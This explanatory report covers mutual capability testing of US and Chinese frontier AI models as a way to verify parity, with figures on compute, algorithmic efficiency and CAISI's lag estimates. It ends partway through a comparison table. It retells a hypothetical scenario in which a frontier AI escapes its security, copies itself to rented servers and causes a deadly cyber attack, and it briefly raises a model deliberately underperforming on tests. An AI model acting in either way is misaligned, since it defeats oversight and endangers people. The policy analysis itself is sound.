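# Testing rival states' AI models as a measure of parity

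## What does it mean to compare countries' AI by testing their models?

Mutual model testing is a proposed way for two states to find out whether their artificial intelligence (AI) is about equally capable. Each state would run agreed tests on the other's frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, and the two would compare results. The idea addresses a problem with balancing AI by counting hardware. Suppose two rivals sign a chip cap, an agreed limit on the number or total power of the AI chips each may hold, and inspectors confirm that both hold 100,000. Each government still suspects that the other's models are better, because the other side may have superior training methods or better data, which a chip count doesn't measure. Both want to know whether they have parity, meaning a difference in AI capability small enough that they agree to treat it as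 none. Writers on the subject usually have the United States and China in mind.

### How chips become a working model

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, whose values are set by training. The developer feeds in text broken into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In a later stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further with worked examples and rewards for good answers, so that the model follows instructions, writes code and operates software tools. The developer can then freeze the weights and run the model. In this stage, called inference, chips compute a reply to each request one token at a time.

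Chips do the arithmetic for both training and running a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines compute as the processing power required to train or run AI models, typically measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums and products of computer arithmetic. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per weight for every token of training text, and running the model takes two per weight for every token it reads or writes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 operations. At the rate above, that is enough to train a model of 100 billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 chips would complete the training in about 29 days. A 1,000-token reply from the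 finished model takes 2 × 10^14 operations, so the training run took as much arithmetic as 50 billion such replies.

Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to the *Summary* of verification research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group. A state with more chips can therefore train a larger model, run more copies of it, or let each copy spend longer on a problem. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate that creating the largest models takes tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas anyone can make small changes to a published model and run it on a modest scale for thousands of dollars. This difference helps testers, who only need to run a rival's model, not rebuild it.

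A model's weights depend on training data and algorithms as well as chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that even a strict limit on training compute would not halt progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving. If engineers in one of the two states find a method that reaches the same capability with half the operations, their 29-day run would take about two weeks on the same number of chips.

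### What a capability evaluation consists of

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do by scoring it on set tasks under stated conditions. To test software repair, for example, the tester might give the model 200 faulty programs to fix. A script then runs hidden checks on each repaired program, and the score is the share that pass. When answers can't be checked automatically, as with a plan for a laboratory experiment, human experts or a second model grade them against a written marking scheme.

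A model's score depends as much on the test conditions as on the tasks. These conditions include the harness, which is the software, tools and token budget the model has while it works. If the task is to fix a broken program, one harness might let the model run the program, read the error messages and try again for hours, while another might allow only a single written answer. The same model can score very differently under the two, so a score measures the model and harness together. If two states each used their own harness and then exchanged scores, they would learn little about how their models compare.

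Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The tester may rewrite the instructions, supply better tools, generate many answers and keep the best, or train the model further on similar tasks. A tester who gives up early will record a lower score for the same model than one who persists.

Passing a test is stronger evidence about a model's capability than failing one. If a model repairs a program, and the answer was not already in its training data, then it can repair that program. If it fails, the tester has learned only that it failed with those tools, those instructions and that budget. A score is therefore a lower bound on a model's capability, and not an upper bound unless the tester has some independent reason to think that the elicitation was thorough.

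### From measuring to verifying

An evaluation measures what a model does, while verification checks whether a claim is true. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national rules, similarly distinguishes capability testing from audit and certification, though it notes that legal instruments often treat the two together. Rivals testing each other's models would need both, since they would have to measure the models and have grounds for believing they had measured the right thing.

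Harack and colleagues define treaty verification as any process by which the members can assess each other's compliance. They call the state that tries to demonstrate its compliance the Prover, and the state or institution that examines the evidence the Verifier. When states test each other's models, each is both Prover and Verifier. Some verification needs no help from the Prover. The naval powers that met in Washington in the early 1920s did without inspections of each other's fleets because they thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up. Governments can similarly test any foreign model that is publicly available, and some already do. But a state can keep a model hidden, and a rival can then test it only by stealing it or with the owner's cooperation.

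Wasil and colleagues say the Verifier should be very likely to notice a violation, and should notice it before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. Their ten methods, which include satellite images, customs records, inspections and self-reporting chips, are all meant to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, and none of them tests what a model can do.

A promise must also be one that evidence can support or contradict. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses turning governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims". To be checkable, the claim "Our AI is no better than yours" would have to specify the models, the tasks, the harness and the largest difference the parties will still count as parity.

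### Where the proposal comes from

Scher and Thiergart (2024), two researchers on MIRI's technical governance team, make the case for testing a rival's models in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report published in November 2024. They discuss three things that a treaty might require states to verify: where the AI chips are, whether known chips are taking part in a large training run, and whether evaluations of a model are authentic. On the third, they argue that evaluating another country's systems could build trust that all parties are keeping a promise to move slowly. They add that evaluations are "a more direct measure of AI capabilities progress than compute thresholds". Compute thresholds limit the operations that go into training a model, which are an input to its capability, while evaluations test the capability itself.

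For motivation, they refer the reader to "Story 1", one of three imagined futures in their appendix. In the late 2020s, AI systems can replace people in significant portions of AI research. The US and Chinese governments see what this will do to their economies and armed forces, and each consolidates its companies into a national project. Then a frontier system breaks out of its security measures, copies itself onto rented servers and carries out a cyber attack that disables critical infrastructure and causes hundreds of deaths. The international community shuts down and deletes every copy, but takes the episode as a warning of worse to come. In the story, stopping AI development altogether would be ideal, but each government fears that the other will race ahead. They settle for measures that relieve the pressure on both, and they need a way to check that both comply.

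No one in the story tests another country's model, and the measure it gives as an example is a limit on the size of new training runs. The story does describe a situation in which tests would be useful, because both governments would prefer to slow down and neither will take the other's word. Scher and Thiergart want to know whether progress is slow, and the story's agreement is not about equality between the countries. This fits their institute's view that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, whichever country built it.

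The idea of testing models to keep states in balance comes from related research. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies tamper-resistant processors that could sit beside AI chips and verify what the chips have done. It also considers ways to stop one state from pulling ahead, including caps on the inputs of AI development, such as model size or total FLOP, and caps on its outputs, as measured by capability evaluations. Input caps are easier to put in place. Aarne and Petrie think output caps would guard more robustly against a capability advantage, but would require evaluations that hold up against an opponent determined to fool them.

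Diplomacy has so far not come close to having rival states hand over their AI models for testing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such an exchange does not involve handing over a model. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said he thought any arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

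### Level, capped or slow

Test results might support any of three claims, and discussions of AI treaties slide easily from one to another.

Parity is a comparison between two states at one moment. To establish it, the parties need fair estimates, on the same scale, of the best AI each side has.

A ceiling is a fixed limit that no party may exceed, and each state's models are judged against it separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty text, sets an extreme ceiling by forbidding any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, the draft also bars activities that materially advance towards it. A more modest ceiling would cover particular dangerous abilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees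 for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that states could in some cases verify that the systems they are developing do not threaten the security of others. Staying below such a ceiling does not make two states equal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which treats the balance of power as a separate subject, points out that an AI without any plainly threatening capability might still speed up research in general, and the results could be used against a rival.

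Measuring pace means comparing a state's models with its own earlier models. The agreement in "Story 2" of Scher and Thiergart's appendix depends only on a claim about pace. The United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and has a system that can do almost any remote job. China threatens war because it fears that American AI will rapidly reach superhuman levels. The two countries then sign a mostly one-directional agreement under which China checks that American development is moving slowly. Nobody in the story assumes that the two countries are at parity or will reach it.

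Test results can support one claim but not another, as an invented example shows. Two states agree on a test marked out of 100, with a ceiling of 60. State A's best model scores 55 and state B's scores 54. Unknown to everyone, the testers' elicitation is mediocre and understates both scores by ten points, so the true figures are 65 and 64. The finding of parity is still correct, because the error is the same for both models and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The finding that both are under the ceiling is false. A finding about the pace of progress is reliable only if the testers keep missing the same ten points. If better methods recover eight of those points by the following year, both states will seem to have advanced sharply even if neither has trained a new model.

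Two countries can also stay within the ceiling and the pace limit without being at parity. Suppose A scores 30 and B scores 55, and both have promised to gain no more than five points a year. If each gains two points a year, both stay within every limit but remain 25 points apart.

### What any such test must satisfy

For an evaluation between states to count as evidence, Scher and Thiergart set three conditions.

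- **The right model.** The Verifier needs confidence that the model under test is the one that matters, for instance the model that the other state has put to use, or the one that came out of a declared training run. Otherwise a state could submit last year's model and keep this year's in a locked building.
- **Secrets protected.** The developer must keep its weights, since a rival who copied them would have the product of the whole training run for the price of a file transfer. The tester has something to hide as well: a developer who saw the questions in advance could train the model on the answers.
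- **True capability measured.** The tasks must capture the ability that the agreement is about, and the elicitation must bring out what the model can do in real use, even if the developer, or the model itself, would rather it did badly.

The conditions can conflict. A fixed list of questions reveals little about a model, but thorough elicitation may require the tester to train it further or examine its internal workings, and each of these steps brings a foreign government closer to access to the model's weights.

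## What do chip counts miss about a country's AI, and what do tests miss?

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-3, trained in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that the company released five years later. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores substantially better on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. An inspector who counted only the chips used to train each model and the days they ran would have missed this difference.

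Researchers describe the difference with the idea of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is measured against an older method, whose efficiency is set at 1. A new method that reaches the same capability with a third of the operations has an efficiency of 3. A developer who spends 10^25 operations on it gets a model that would have taken 3 × 10^25 with the old method. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares this to owning more hardware. When two states hold equal chips under a cap, any gap in their effective compute comes from efficiency.

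The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because better training data may account for most of the gain, as Epoch AI argues. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and text generated by other models. In distillation, for instance, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% as much training compute, although the larger model had to be trained first.

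### How fast efficiency grows

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about three each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, based it on how well 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started with a known formula that relates prediction error to the number of weights in a model and the amount of text it trained on. They then added terms that let each weight and each word count for more each year, and fitted the expanded formula to the data. In their preferred version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

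That figure is now mainly of historical interest. The data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so they leave out the later post-training methods that produced models that reason at length. The formula also gives every developer the same efficiency at any given date, which is a flaw when comparing states. Epoch AI's essay, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, calls this assumption clearly false and reports a critic's argument that true growth could be up to nine times slower.

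A later estimate is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to put models that had taken different tests on one scale. They assumed that a score rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability overtakes the test's difficulty, and estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

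C = k ln F + b

Here k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because each generation came in several sizes built with the same methods. On average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6. The weak point is k, which differs between LLaMA generations. The full range of results runs from 1× a year, which means no progress, to 50×. Tracking the models with the best methods, whether or not they were the most capable, gave a central estimate of 9×.

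The highest figures are for catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model's level falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a published index of test scores, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with successively less compute. The median line falls by 16× a year and a weighted average by about 60×. Individual lines range from 2× to about 30,000×. A critic commenting on the full post took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, but agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

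Epoch AI's essay reviews all three studies and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The estimates are so uncertain partly because many developers don't disclose their training compute, and partly because tests become too easy within a year or two, which leaves few models to compare over a long period. Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, which can make progress look faster than it is.

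### What an eight-month lag could hide

Suppose states A and B have the same number of chips, but B uses the methods A used eight months ago. (Eight months is an invented figure, not a measurement of the American lead over China.) If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, A's effective compute is r^(8/12) times B's. The last column of the table shows how many chips A would need to match B's 100,000.

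| Efficiency growth per year | Source | A's advantage in effective compute | A's chips equivalent to 100,000 of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.1× | 48,000 |
| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 3.3× | 30,000 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 4.6× | 22,000 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 6.3× | 16,000 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 15× | 6,500 |

Even the smallest of these gaps would matter to a government that had negotiated over chips by the thousand. On Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, a 3.3× advantage corresponds to about 0.2 units of capability, roughly the difference between the best and tenth-best models in late 2025. But the parties couldn't simply write a correction factor into the treaty, because the same study's range of 1× to 50× a year is compatible with anything from no hidden gap to one of nearly 14×.

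The bottom two rows probably overstate A's advantage in building a model better than any that exists. Catching up takes fewer resources partly because followers can distil from the leader's models and know in advance that the goal is reachable. Neither advantage helps a developer who is already in front. A high catch-up rate also helps B, provided it can access A's models or learn how A built them.

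Another reason to doubt that the table would hold under a chip cap is that some algorithmic improvements save more compute in larger training runs. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models of old and new designs and compared the compute they needed. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one that took more compute. Most of the other changes they tested helped about equally at every size, and together these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they attribute 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run.

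If they are right, much of the measured growth in efficiency came from making training runs bigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5× a year. A cap that stopped runs from growing would therefore slow efficiency gains too, and an eight-month difference in methods would hide less than the table suggests. The evidence for this is thin, however. Epoch AI points out that the experiments were tiny and that the conclusion depends on extrapolating their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

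### Why states would still count chips

Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that only a handful of suppliers provide the memory and lithography machines those plants need. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory and follow them to their data centres. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips this way than search for secret data centres, because several small sites might be able to train a model together. A model's weights are much harder to track. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a state that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to its rivals that every copy was gone.

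Chip counts can also be incomplete. Smugglers leave few records, governments may refuse to open military sites, and a state that expects a limit may stockpile chips before it takes effect. Small holdings are costly to monitor, and the verification plan in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

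The strongest argument for counting chips is that the count can reveal a country's potential for future gains, which test scores don't measure. A test measures one finished model, but the chips that trained it can start on its successor the next day. Suppose A and B submit models with equal scores, but A holds 100,000 chips and B holds 400,000. B's methods may be worse, so that it needed four times the compute to match A. Or its methods may be just as good and it used only a quarter of its chips. In that case, it can train its next model on four times the compute without discovering anything new. By the formula above, that would add 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23 units of capability, about five months of progress at the 2025 rate of 0.55 units a year. If B's methods are worse, it can make the same gain once it learns A's.

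Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central figures, a chip cap would therefore have cut the 2025 pace by a little under half. Barnett warns that such caps become less effective as efficiency improves, because a developer needs fewer chips each year to build a model of a given capability. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and counting chips would be useless if a single consumer chip ever became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

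### Equal scores, unequal amounts of work

Chips also determine how many copies of a model a state can run. Barnett writes that a single copy needs only a few chips. Suppose countries A and B have equally good models for repairing software, and each copy runs on eight chips and repairs one program an hour. With 100,000 chips, A can run 12,500 copies and repair 300,000 programs a day, while B, with 20,000 chips, can run 2,500 copies and repair 60,000. A test of the two models would show a tie, even though A can repair five times as many programs.

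Equal chips don't guarantee equal numbers of copies either, because engineers keep finding ways to run models with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a main estimate that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. At the central rate, a state eight months behind would get fewer than half as many copies from the same chips. Testers could detect this difference by recording how much compute each model used on each task as well as whether it succeeded.

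The value of the extra copies depends on the work. A government checking a million programs for security flaws can divide them among the copies, and five times as many copies will finish about five times as fast. Research is harder to divide. Tadepalli points out that in standard economic models of research, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and models AI research as a range of tasks that depend on one another. In this model, capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. The tasks that only people can do limit progress on the others, however many copies a state runs.

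The next table applies Tadepalli's formula to two states, A and B, with research staffs of equal size. It uses the paper's baseline assumption about how far one task can make up for another. A's chips supply 50 times as much labour as its human staff, and B's supply 10 times as much as its own. The entries give research output as a multiple of what the staff would produce without AI.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | A's output | B's output | Limit with unlimited copies |
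|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.2 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 25 | 9.9 | 62 |

When AI can do half the tasks, five times the AI labour gives A only about 20% more research than B. When AI can do 80% of them, the same advantage gives A two and a half times as much as B. Equal test scores would therefore become weaker evidence of parity as AI improved, since the difference in chips would matter more. In Tadepalli's model, extra copies also can't make up for lower quality. If B's AI alone moved from 50% to 80%, B's output would rise to 9.9, which A couldn't match with any number of copies of its weaker AI. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and the published evidence on how far tasks can replace one another is weak.

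### Which question each measure answers

Test scores are better evidence of whether two states' models can do the same things now, because they reflect the methods and data behind a model as well as the chips. For estimating how much each state could train and run over the next few years, chip counts are better. Under a treaty meant to equalise the total work that AI can do for each side, the parties would need both measures, plus the compute that each model uses per task. Baker and colleagues add that even a fully verified number, whether a training total or a test score, needs a separate argument that limiting it achieves what the parties want.

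States that had both test scores and verified records of training compute could also estimate the hidden gap in efficiency. Suppose A and B each spent 10^26 operations on training, and B's model scored 0.2 units lower on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. With k at 0.168, A's methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. But k was 0.20 for one LLaMA generation and 0.12 for another, which would make the advantage 2.7× or 5.3×. Even if the parties accepted all the measurements, their estimates of A's efficiency advantage could therefore differ by a factor of two.

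## How do governments and researchers measure the gap between US and Chinese models?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has published some of the most detailed measurements of how far Chinese models trail American ones. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind US models in performance, cost and security. It later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released that November, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. On 1 May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier.

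### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so CAISI could run its own copy. It rented Nvidia chips from a cloud provider and used DeepSeek's recommended settings, including the longest reasoning mode. To rule out installation errors that would make the model look weak, CAISI first ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score.

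CAISI then used nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in five domains. The cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, draws on 285 difficult puzzles in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real faults from public software projects. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote, the model rewrites a working tool in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. The rest cover science, abstract reasoning and competition mathematics. CAISI describes two of the benchmarks as held out, meaning that developers should not have been able to train on them. These are PortBench and a semi-private part of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 that a few outside parties may have seen.

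On tasks that take many steps, every model used the same simple agent program and had the same budget of one million weighted tokens for PortBench and the cyber puzzles, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later evaluation with the same budgets, gives the weights. Output tokens count in full, each distinct input token counts 23%, and all input, including text the model rereads at every step, counts another 2%. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 distinct ones and rereads text until its total input reaches 20 million has used 715,000 weighted tokens.

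The table gives CAISI's figures for the share of tasks that V4 Pro and two US models solved. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two months before V4 Pro came out, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in the comparison.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
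| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the subject. V4 Pro solved 97% of one set of mathematics problems, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, but only 32% of the cyber puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The 32% is less certain than the other figures because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and estimated V4 Pro's score on the rest.

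### How nine scores become one

Averaging the nine percentages would treat a point on an easy test as equal to a point on a hard one. CAISI instead uses item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates abilities and difficulties together, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did for their scale. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

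p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. The chance approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as ability falls below it. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the record of successes and failures, here from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, some of them older. The five domains count equally in the fit, and so do the benchmarks within each domain.

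The gap between two models is easiest to read in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the formula, the odds of solving a task are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When one model's odds are divided by another's, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio is the same on every task. CAISI stretches the abilities onto a scale where each 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 and V4 Pro 800 ± 28. The difference is 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 is about 12.5. On any given task, then, V4 Pro's odds of success are about 12.5 times lower. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margins allow anything from 10 to 16 times. (In July CAISI described its scale as tenfold odds for every 400 points. If the May scale was the same and "triple" was a rounding, the ratio is nearer 14.)

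If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.8% of the time, and detecting that difference would take thousands of trials. So the mathematics scores can be almost level even though the overall ratings are far apart.

GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on OTIS-AIME 2025, so its odds of success there have no finite value. In the other eight rows of the table, its odds are well under 12.5 times V4 Pro's. Even on the cyber puzzles, they are only about five times better. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. For example, if V4 Pro solves three tasks 7%, 50% and 93% of the time, and GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 times better on each, GPT-5.5 solves them about 48%, 93% and 99% of the time. The average scores are then 50% and 80%, an odds ratio of only 4 to 1.

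### From points to months

Policymakers may struggle to interpret a rating gap, so CAISI also expresses it as time. It identifies when the best US models performed at the Chinese model's current level. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and CAISI's trend lines for the two countries are also roughly eight months apart.

On these figures, US models gained about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. The 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's rating therefore equals only about half a month of progress. That is too small to matter much, so any dispute over the eight-month gap has to be about the choice of tests or the test conditions.

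However, the estimate measures the time since American models were as capable as V4 Pro, which can differ from the time Chinese developers will need to reach GPT-5.5's level. If Chinese models gained 40 points a month, they would need more than 11 months to make up 460 points.

The gap in months is also measured between public releases, and some developers delay releasing a model that already works. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to trusted cyber defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks of safety work. If US companies hold back their best systems longer than Chinese companies do,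 this measure understates the American lead.

### Why DeepSeek's own results implied two months

DeepSeek published its own test results when it released V4 Pro. CAISI interprets them as showing that the model is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Tests of the same model therefore led to two different estimates of its lag behind US models, two months and eight months.

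CAISI's own table explains much of the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified and the five science and mathematics tests, V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%, which is consistent with DeepSeek's results. On the cyber puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. A developer that reports mainly on tests like those in the first group can truthfully show that its model matches Opus 4.6.

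One possible reason is that DeepSeek trained its model with the well-known tests in mind, or that their answers had leaked into the training data. This looks most likely in software, where V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public benchmark and by 16 on the private one. But the two benchmarks also involve different tasks, repairing a fault in one and rewriting a whole tool in the other. V4 Pro also did badly on the cyber puzzles, which are public, so it may be weaker at long, unfamiliar tasks than at exam questions. To separate the two explanations, testers would need public and private versions of the same task, which CAISI's suite lacks.

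The same pattern appeared with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI's figure for V4 Pro deserves more weight than the other one as a general estimate, because CAISI committed to its test suite before seeing the results and included tests the developer couldn't have prepared for. But CAISI also chose the five domains, so the suite isn't neutral.

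### Later models, and cyber skills on their own

CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. That is two months shorter than the lag in May, but some of the apparent gain may come from a change in the tests. The results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro had trailed badly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

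The report also rates cyber skills on a separate scale, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 in July and put the lag at four to seven months. The model performed like Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks that each test a specific skill. It performed only like Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack through a long chain of steps. V4 Pro also matched older closed systems in these tests, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed on this comparison.

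A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the UK and US government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test of it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best US models reached it on about half of the 41 flaws.

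Estimates vary most for GLM-5.3, which followed in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI put it about four months behind leading US systems on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that its score on Epoch AI's cyber index matches that of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Anthropic found it nearly level with Mythos, producing working attacks in 12% of attempts compared with 14% for Mythos. In tests by the security firm Irregular, also described by The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.

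Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that two Chinese models matched or beat five US models in a test by the Israeli firm A Security. The firm planted flaws in newly built web applications so that no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run. GLM-5.3 found 86%, equal to the best of the five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The test didn't include any Anthropic models. Each model worked inside A Security's four-agent system, which gave it 100 prepared leads, so it had less planning to do than it would in a 32-step attack. AISI had found GLM-5.2 furthest behind in planning over many steps.

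Token budgets may affect results as much as harnesses do. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured the length of hacking task (in hours of expert work) that a model completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus also found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is more than most estimates of China's lag. Giving both models the same budget is fair only if both would gain about equally from a larger one.

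### How the estimates compare

Other organizations have also estimated the lag. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts Chinese models three to twelve months behind, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the center's report. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI put open models four months behind closed ones in May 2026.

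| Reported by | Model or group that trails | Skills tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's selection | about 2 |
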